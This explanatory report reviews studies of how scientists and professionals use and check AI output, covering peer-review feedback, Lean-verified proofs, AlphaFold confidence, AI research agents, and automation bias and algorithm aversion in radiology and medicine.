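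In an invented example, b is 0, the human's weight is 0.02 and the machine's is 4. A neuroscientist chooses B with a confidence of 80 out of 100, which contributes −1.6. The machine chooses A, but its two perplexities differ by only 0.1, which contributes 0.4. The total is −1.2, so the probability of A is 23% and the program chooses B, as the human did. If the perplexities had differed by 0.7, the total would have been 1.2 and the program would have chosen A.

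A weaker judge can add accuracy in this way because she only has to be better than the model on the cases where she changes its answer. The neuroscientists were right about 70% of the time overall, but 82% of the time when their confidence was high. If a model is right on only 55% of the cases where it is least sure, a highly confident neuroscientist is still right on 82% of those cases, and their errors are independent, then she will be right in 79% of their disagreements. She needs to be right in more than half of them to improve on the model.

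Adding the human judgements improved all seven teams of one, two or three models. When Yáñez and colleagues removed the confidence ratings, teams with a human were no longer reliably better. This fits the earlier result about fixed weights, since a program given only each party's answer will in effect choose the same party's answer in every disagreement. But leaving out confidence did not harm the teams of people and machines on the distorted photographs from the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

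The seven improvements are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because every team used the same 503 human judgements. Yáñez and colleagues chose models and cases with a fairly small gap between human and machine performance, because a far better machine might leave a human little to add. The method may therefore fail with the much stronger models that scientists now have. The study shows that neuroscientists had useful information that the models lacked, but it does not show that neuroscientists would know when to reject a model's answer if they saw it.

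### AI feedback for peer reviewers

Peer reviewers have to judge a paper and explain its faults in terms its authors can use. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI helps with the explanation. The study covered 44,831 reviews for ICLR 2025, a major AI conference, and randomly selected half of them for AI feedback.

The system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read the paper and the review about an hour after the reviewer submitted it. It then sent her private comments, which she could ignore. These were requests to make vague criticisms more specific, pointers to passages that might answer her questions, or notes about unprofessional remarks. One reviewer had asked only about performance on Llama. After the system pointed to results for Llama 2 in the paper, the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 with a particular dataset.

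Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect, since it leaves out selected reviews that received no comments, mostly because they were already good. Across all selected reviews, at least 22% of reviewers made changes, still more than twice the control rate.

Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues chose those cases from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. The revised reviews were also longer, and they cite other research showing that raters tend to favour long reviews.

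The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for AI feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The conference may still have chosen better papers, but the study had no independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance. The study also rarely tested whether AI can correct a reviewer's misunderstanding, because the system commented on a misunderstanding only when it could quote a passage that showed the mistake. The feedback made reviews clearer, but we don't know whether it made the reviewers' judgements more accurate.

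### Finding errors in published papers

Known errors provide a firmer standard. The economist Abel Brodeur, David Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, used papers from leading social science journals, including several with coding errors they knew about but had not made public. (This is not the Brodeur of the emergency department study.) Between February and November 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours with one paper, its data and its code.

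Some teams worked without AI, while others could use ChatGPT as they liked. People in the AI-led teams had to pass everything through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, code or data themselves. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The teams first had to reproduce some of the paper's results by running the original code. They then looked for errors and suggested two robustness checks, which test whether a result holds after a reasonable change in method. A major error is one that could affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in the outcome variable.

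| | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Suggested two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams with ChatGPT did not clearly do better than teams without it on any of these measures, and they found fewer than half as many major errors. The differences in minor errors could be due to chance. Teams with ChatGPT may have found fewer major errors because people who ask it what code does read less of the code themselves, but the experiment didn't test this. The human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata found far more major errors than any other group, so the average difference may not apply to all kinds of teams.

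The AI-led figures are now mostly of historical interest because they depended on 2024 models and on people who had to work without looking at the material. Abel Brodeur and colleagues treat 37% as a lower bound. The result for the AI-assisted teams may last longer if it came from how people divided their attention, but only repeating the study with newer models could show whether it does.

The table also shows why reproducing a result is a weak check. Nearly all the human-only teams reproduced the published numbers, but many also found serious mistakes in the same papers. Code with an error will usually give the same wrong number every time it runs.

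### Four ways to check a result from an AI

When an AI proposes the result itself, scientists can check it in several ways, and a pass means something different for each.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The proof assistant Lean accepts a proof | The conclusion follows from the assumptions | Whether the formal statement is the intended one, and whether it is new or important |
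| A laboratory test agrees with a prediction | The prediction held in this experiment | Whether it holds in other conditions, and whether the researchers interpreted the measurement correctly |
| AlphaFold has high confidence in part of a protein | Similar predictions have usually been accurate | Whether this one is accurate |
| An expert accepts the work | The expert found no serious fault | Whether she missed something, and whether another expert would agree |

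### Proofs that a computer can verify

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Once someone writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, a small, well-tested program can check that every step follows from the rules. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on how persuasive it sounds.

People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they wanted. For example, when Lean subtracts natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), it gives 0 whenever the result would be negative. It therefore accepts a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every n, although in ordinary arithmetic the answer is −1. An expert would notice this in one line, but a similar slip can be hard to find in a long list of definitions. A writer can also use the word "sorry" to mark a step as unproved, so readers should check that no such steps remain.

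In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten old problems in mathematics and computer science, all with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reports that the proofs contain no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. OpenAI's October release was much bigger and less thoroughly checked. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) describes 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems.

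The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point. If each family has one main result, about 216 results still depended on people reading the proofs.

Reports differ on whether anyone outside OpenAI had checked the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) says that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed them, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026) says that the group has not endorsed them. The second report is more plausible, because the group's known role was to advise on how to publish the results, and expert review of a major proof can take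 months or years.

OpenAI had already seen how hard it is to judge unformalized proofs. In February 2026, it attempted ten unpublished problems that mathematicians had set for an AI challenge called First Proof. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* (2026) reports that the company first claimed six likely solutions, then withdrew one.

The number of attempts also matters. Suppose an AI attempts 4,000 problems and solves 300. If a reader accepts every correct proof and only 2% of the 3,700 wrong ones, she will accept 74 wrong proofs, or about one in five of those she accepts. A reader who is accurate enough to check occasional proofs from colleagues may therefore accept too many wrong ones when an AI produces thousands.

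Lean can't confirm how an AI found a proof. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it hasn't released the prompts. According to Engadget, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told *Scientific American* that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. His objection is to the claims about the model's ability, and a proof that Lean accepts is valid however many attempts the model needed.

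### Laboratory tests and AlphaFold's confidence

An experiment can provide evidence that neither the AI nor the scientist had before. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which compounds stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and used it to rank about 6,000 drugs and drug candidates. Of the 99 high-ranking compounds they tested, 51 stopped the growth, compared with 2 of the 63 compounds with the lowest scores.

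Testing some low-ranking compounds was a good idea, because otherwise nobody learns what the model has missed. The chemist with 300 compounds could also test a few of her low-ranking ones.

Researchers still have to interpret an experiment correctly. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab, a laboratory run by robots and AI, had made more than 40 new materials. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the materials was new. One reason was that software had analysed the X-ray measurements of the robots' samples, and its analysis was unreliable.

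AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, comes with a check that takes much less work. A protein is a chain of units called residues, and the 2021 version of AlphaFold scores each one from 0 to 100. The score predicts how closely AlphaFold's distances between that residue and its neighbours would match those in a structure determined by experiment. A score above 90 means very high confidence, while one below 50 often means that this part of the protein has no fixed shape.

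A scientist can use these scores to decide which parts of a prediction to rely on and which to test. But the scores come from the same network as the prediction, so they aren't independent evidence. They also cover only each residue's immediate surroundings. Two sections of a protein can both score above 90 even when AlphaFold places them at the wrong angle to each other, so it separately estimates that kind of error.

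*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger et al., 2023) compared predictions directly with experimental data. Many matched very closely, but some parts predicted with very high confidence were wrong. Such errors may not matter much to a biologist who wants a rough idea of a protein's shape, but someone designing a drug to fit into a small pocket would want an experiment.

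Having the same AI repeat its work is another weak check. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes a system that ran online experiments with human participants and wrote up the results. When the researchers reran one study five times on the same question and data, the analyses differed but reached the same broad conclusions. That agreement rules out some chance errors, but all five runs could share a mistake because they came from the same system.

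### When experts have to read the work

Some research cannot be checked by verifying a formal statement or running a single experiment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and a budget of $3,000 for the model. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

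The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to machines that kept crashing, and they supplied code that reproduced every result. Their reasoning was much worse. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals to detect a change in its data. When these failed, it concluded that no such signals would help, which the paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". Rerunning the code would confirm the paper's numbers without exposing this mistake.

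The agents also got feedback from AI reviewers. One, a separate agent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same faults as the human experts but listed the serious ones beside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents also gave too much weight to an outside AI tool that recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell how good the stricter AI reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

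The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. But the faults were plain enough that bias is unlikely to explain both rejections, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

Ordinary peer review would have been a less reliable check. The NeurIPS conference tested its review process in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. An AI developer can take advantage of this by submitting many papers and announcing only the successes. If a bad paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

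### When is checking cheaper than producing?

Some answers are easy to check because they contain everything needed to test them. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but checking 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. A finished Lean proof is also easy to check, although someone has to write it in Lean first. The same is true of a successful reproduction of a published table, since anyone can compare the two sets of numbers. So even the AI-led teams' 37% success rate could be useful to a journal that can't afford to have people check every paper.

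A claim that something doesn't exist is usually much harder to check. If ChatGPT reports that some code contains no major errors, a researcher has to read the code to verify this. To judge the agent's claim that no internal signals would help, Nguyen had to know which ones it hadn't tried. He could do this with little effort only because he had already spent months on the question himself.

We can compare these cases with a simple formula:

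cost per confirmed result = (C + V) / p

C is the time or money needed to produce one candidate, V is the time or money needed to check it, and p is the share of candidates that pass. The formula assumes the check makes no mistakes. Suppose the chemist tests one compound at a time, each test takes three weeks, and the ranking takes almost no time. If 5% of the compounds work and she picks at random, she needs an average of 60 weeks for each success. If half of the compounds at the top of the model's list work, she needs six. The AI saves her an average of 54 weeks per success, although each test takes just as long.

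AI is also reducing C quickly. OpenAI estimates that finding its ten August solutions cost roughly $2,000, or $200 each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026). When candidates are that cheap, nearly all the cost is in checking them. If a mathematician took two weeks to read each of the 216 unformalized results from October, reading them all would take more than eight years. The two AI-written papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues each cost less than $1,500 in model use, plus computing time, but a proper review took an expert days. Neither paper passed, so the work produced no confirmed answer.

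### Choosing which idea to test

When tests are expensive, scientists could benefit most from AI that helps them choose what to test, but they would need to be careful about how they judge its suggestions. In a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, experts rated research ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from other experts. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same team had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from one of the two sources. Once reviewers saw the results, scores fell more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the AI's lead disappeared.

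The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had a similar problem. Their first hypotheses were close to the original authors', but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. This suggests that proposing a good idea and knowing when to give up on it are quite different skills. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

None of these experiments tested whether scientists choose better hypotheses with an AI's advice than without it. BrainBench gives some reason to think they might, since the models' forecasts contained information that the neuroscientists lacked. In a good trial, scientists would rank possible experiments before and after seeing an AI's forecasts. Researchers would then run a random sample from the whole list, because running only the top-ranked experiments would not reveal good ones that had been ranked low.

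### Can AI give scientists an illusion of understanding?

A scientist can have a correct result and still understand it less well than she thinks. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warn about this in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), where they describe three illusions. Scientists may believe they understand something because an AI can predict it. They may believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. And they may treat an AI as having no point of view, although its training data and its makers' choices give it one.

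BrainBench shows how the first illusion could arise. A lab that used a model to forecast its experiments might be right more often without being able to explain why. Messeri and Crockett fear that science as a whole could produce more while understanding less. They base this partly on psychological research into how people mistake knowledge they can look up for their own. Their warning is reasonable, but they did not measure what happens to scientists who use AI.

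Some evidence supports the second illusion, or at least the narrowing behind it. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI research covered about a 5% narrower range of topics. The study compared different scientists and papers, so differences other than AI use could explain part of these gaps. The comparisons also can't show whether the scientists believed they were covering a wider range of topics than they were.

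Two philosophers had already made arguments that can serve as replies. Eamon Duede, in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), separates finding an idea from justifying it. If a network identifies a possible antibiotic and an experiment shows that it works, scientists can accept the result without understanding the network. Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that scientists can learn about the world from a model whose workings they can't follow, as long as they have good evidence that the model's patterns correspond to the real causes.

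Duede's reply works well when there is an independent check, but it doesn't address Messeri and Crockett's worry. They could accept that the antibiotic works and still object that the chemist doesn't know why. Lean is an especially clear case, because it can establish beyond reasonable doubt that a theorem is true even when no person has followed the proof. Sullivan's condition is more demanding, and the models tested on BrainBench don't meet it. They predict results well, but nobody has shown that they do so by tracking what happens in the brain.

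Researchers could test for the first illusion directly. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as a zip or a flush toilet, then to explain in detail how each one works and rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Researchers could give the same test to scientists who reached a result with an AI and to others who reached it without one. If the ratings fell further in the first group, that would support Messeri and Crockett's main claim.

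## Why do professionals follow wrong advice and reject right advice?

A professional who disagrees with an AI has to judge which of them is right about the case at hand. Overreliance (following wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting right advice) are both errors in this judgment. Few professionals can run a test to find out, so most have to go by how plausible the advice seems.

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right on 60 of them. Right advice tends to seem more plausible to the doctor than wrong advice, but she can't always tell them apart. She follows any advice that seems plausible enough, and the more she trusts the AI, the less plausible its advice has to be. Psychologists model such choices with signal detection theory, which treats the plausibility of right and wrong advice as two overlapping bell curves. In the first three rows of the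 table, the peaks of the curves are one standard deviation apart. In the last row they are two apart, so the doctor confuses right and wrong advice less often.

| Doctor | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Medium trust | 19 | 12 | 31 |
| High trust | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Medium trust, better at judging advice | 10 | 6 | 16 |

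Going from medium to high trust removes 13 cases of underreliance and adds 12 of overreliance. The trade-off isn't always this even. Low trust does badly here because the AI is right in most disagreements, and if it were right in only 40 of the 100, high trust would do badly instead. But a hospital that tells its staff to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, can only reduce one kind of error by adding some of the other. The staff have to get better at judging the advice to reduce both.

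### Wrong ratings on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

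| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps are very large, but part of each may come from right suggestions helping the radiologists rather than wrong ones harming them, because the radiologists never rated the mammograms without a suggestion.

One likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little. A radiologist who sees a suggestion of "probably benign" needs a reason to move away from it. Anchoring can also cause underreliance. If she forms her own opinion first, she may adjust it too little after seeing the AI's advice. Anchoring probably isn't the main cause of either error, though, since the chest X-ray experiment with CheXpert found no evidence that the order of readings affected accuracy.

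People also follow wrong advice because they stop looking for evidence against it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI wrongly suggested that a mammogram with cancer was clear, the radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at those cases less often and for less time. Some may have missed the cancer because they barely looked at it, and better judgement about ambiguous shadows would not have helped them.

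People can also accept advice without looking again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents (doctors training to be radiologists) explained why they had changed a rating after seeing an AI's output. Sometimes the output showed something they had overlooked, and about as often they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When they changed only how confident they were, it was mainly because they trusted the AI, not because they had found new evidence.

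*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This is risky because the advice that is hardest to check may also be the most likely to contain unnoticed errors.

### Doctors and planted errors

A language model gives reasons with its answer, and those reasons could help a doctor spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into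 three of the six recommendations.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that doctors given error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors given planted errors also chose the right diagnosis less often, by an adjusted 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

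Only three of the second group's six cases contained an error. If these doctors did as well as the others on the three cases without errors, their reasoning scores must have fallen by about 28 points on the three with errors.

The trial by Qazi and colleagues had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests that it can be, describing a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy well below the unaided level. Qazi and colleagues also had no group of untrained doctors. Their trial shows that doctors can still follow wrong advice after a 20-hour course, but the course may still have helped.

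The researchers planted the errors, so GPT-4o's age matters less here than it would in a test of the model's accuracy. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but a doctor who seldom sees a mistake may be less prepared for one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial of a remedy, again planted errors in half of the cases, this time with ChatGPT-5.1.

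### The Wharton study

Doctors may follow wrong advice because they don't know enough to correct it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles that people can solve by thinking a little longer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

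The researchers, from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, gave seven such puzzles to people recruited through a university laboratory or online. Some participants could ask GPT-4o for help. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They used it on about half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

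Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer without checking it. But the 79.8% rate of following wrong answers overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give on their own. If people solve 46% of whichever puzzles they attempt unaided, the overall score of 31.5% implies that they solved only about 19% when they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. That is a loss of 27 points, so about a third of those who followed a wrong answer would have been right without it.

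#### What did the time limit do?

In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. People with the time limit followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 74.6% for those without it. They also followed a smaller share of the right answers (67.4% compared with 80.3%). Gupta, writing about military AI, reports that the time limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it, which makes the effect sound clearer than it was.

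The tripled odds come from a separate analysis that pooled all three experiments, and the confidence interval (1.03 to 9.88) only just excludes no effect. The analysis compares following a wrong answer with rejecting it and then solving the puzzle. Among people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, the time limit reduced the share who rejected its answer and solved the puzzle from about 18% to 6%, while the share who rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong rose from about 6% to 14%. So time pressure mostly made it harder to replace a bad answer with a good one. A targeting officer in a hurry might likewise sense that a recommendation is wrong but have no time to find out what is in the building.

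In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received a small payment for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They still followed most of the wrong advice, but they rejected 42.3% of it, compared with 20.0% without payment and feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right advice (92.2% compared with 87.6%). A general loss of trust would have made them follow less of the right advice, so they had become better at judging it. They also did much better on a puzzle without the chatbot, so part of the gain probably came from trying harder.

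### Giving one's own view too much weight

Most research on underreliance began with human advisers. In a typical experiment, a person estimates a number, sees someone else's estimate and can then revise her own. Researchers measure how far she moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 20%, sees an AI's estimate of 60% and revises hers to 30%, she has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight she gave its advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

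People tend to give their own opinion more weight than an equally good adviser's, a habit the psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger named "egocentric discounting" in 2000. In experiments, people typically move their estimates about 30% of the way towards the advice, when going halfway would usually be better. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's, so their own seems better supported.

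For numerical estimates, this habit reduces accuracy less than one might expect. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has half the expected squared error of either one. Moving only 30% of the way from one's own estimate to the adviser's still reduces that error by 42%. The loss is greater when the adviser is much more accurate than the person being advised.

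In a yes-or-no decision, moving only part of the way towards the AI's advice can have the same result as ignoring it. Suppose a radiologist calls a patient back only if she thinks the chance of cancer is above 50%. If she starts at 20% and moves 30% of the way towards the AI's estimate of 60%, she reaches 32% and clears the patient, as she would have done without the AI.

The average weight people give to advice can also be misleading. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found in 2009 that people often ignored advice completely and at other times moved about halfway toward it. Someone who does each half of the time has an average weight of 0.25, although she never moves a quarter of the way. To improve her decisions, one would need to know why she sometimes ignores the advice.

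Professionals discount AI advice too. The radiologists who saw CheXpert's estimates moved only about 18% of the way towards them.

### Do people dislike algorithms or prefer them?

Egocentric discounting applies to any adviser. Two well-known sets of experiments seem to have opposite results on whether people treat a machine adviser worse than a human one.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, based on their applications. Some participants first saw how accurate a statistical model's forecasts were. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the model's performance were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly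 than in a person who made the same mistake.

Trusting a system less after an error is reasonable, but the error should be weighed together with the system's correct answers. Suppose that an AI is equally likely to be 90% accurate or 60% accurate. If a doctor has seen it give only one answer, and that answer was wrong, the chance that it is 90% accurate falls from 50% to 20%. If she has seen nine correct answers and one mistake, the chance is 91%. A doctor who has seen all ten answers but remembers only the mistake will therefore trust the AI far too little.

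Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reached a different result in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, people estimated a man's weight from a photograph and then received advice. Everyone received the same advice, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. Participants also gave more weight to an algorithm than to people when forecasting the popularity of songs.

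The two results are compatible because Logg's participants got no feedback about the algorithm's mistakes, while those of Dietvorst and colleagues became averse mainly after seeing an algorithm make some. In another of Logg's experiments, people's preference for an algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate instead of someone else's. Even a weight of 0.45 means that people stayed closer to their own estimate than to the algorithm's, so they can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still trust their own judgment most.

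Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found in 2019 that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. A doctor might therefore accept a program's measurement of a tumour but resist its advice on whether to operate on a frail patient, even if the program is equally reliable at both.

These differences may also help explain why radiologists resisted CheXpert but often followed the wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. CheXpert gave probabilities, while the mammogram system suggested finished ratings, with ten correct ones in a row before the wrong ones. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, so they can't show which difference mattered.

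### Does expertise protect against wrong advice?

Experience helps, at least with images. In the mammogram study, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They also did slightly better when it was right, so they were not simply more suspicious of AI. But they still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

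Unlike the mammogram study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans, once under each condition. On normal scans where the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers correctly rated the scan as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With only 30 readings per group, the exact figures are uncertain, and a reader who ignored every mark would have resisted the false alarms as well as the very experienced readers did.

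*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that those with more training were less prone to automation bias. But it counted every answer that matched a wrong suggestion as automation bias, including mistakes that residents would have made without the AI. Residents with more training may therefore have seemed less biased partly because they knew more radiology.

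Expertise can make underreliance worse. Logg and colleagues compared members of the public with national security professionals who regularly made forecasts. The professionals gave less weight to the algorithm's advice, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. The pattern was different for experience of AI in the nine-country military study, where people with a little knowledge of AI were more prone to automation bias than those with almost none.

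*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, concludes that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than inexperienced ones, though the studies' results conflict. The results may conflict partly because expertise helps a clinician catch the AI's mistakes but also makes her more confident in her own judgment, even when it is wrong. Which effect is larger would then depend on how well the AI performs compared with her on the cases in the study.

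### What carries over from the public to professionals?

The tendency to give one's own view too much weight clearly extends to professionals, since it appears in radiologists as well as in students. Both groups also follow wrong advice, but the size of that effect in the Wharton study is a poor guide to its size in hospitals, because the participants were solving trick questions with little at stake and the chatbot was wrong about half of the time.

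Professionals also have to worry about blame. In a 2021 experiment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor less harshly if she had followed the advice than if she had rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave her no similar protection. A doctor who fears a lawsuit therefore has some reason to follow conventional advice even if she suspects it is wrong for her patient.

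Responsibility can also make people more careful. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that students in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch similarly said that users who feel accountable for their own decisions may be less prone to automation bias. Responsibility may lead people to check advice when they have to justify how they reached a decision, but to go along with it when they fear only being blamed for departing from it.

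The biggest difference is probably feedback. The Wharton participants who got it learned within seconds whether they had been right, but a radiologist may wait years to learn about a cancer she missed, if she ever does. She learns about false alarms much sooner, because follow-up tests find nothing. False alarms are also far more common, outnumbering missed cancers by 99 to 1 in the earlier mammogram example.

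If radiologists react to visible mistakes as the participants in *Algorithm Aversion* did, they may learn to dismiss the program's marks but still trust it when it marks nothing. They would then reject right advice about some patients and follow wrong advice about others, without changing their general opinion of the program.

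## Does working with AI improve or weaken the judgement that checks it?

Working with AI can improve or weaken a professional's judgement. A radiologist may learn when a program tends to be wrong and so check it better. But if she hears only about its false alarms, she may learn the wrong lesson from months of work with it. She may also lose a skill because the program now does the work that kept her in practice, and someone who trains with AI from the start may never acquire that skill.

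Even a modest loss of skill can matter when a doctor checks a program's work. Suppose a program marks 90 of every 100 growths in patients' bowels, and a doctor finds 8 of the 10 it misses. That leaves 2 undetected. If her search gets worse and she finds only 6 of the 10, 4 remain undetected. The number of missed growths has doubled, but the doctor and program still find 96%, so the hospital may not notice.

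### Learning when the AI is wrong

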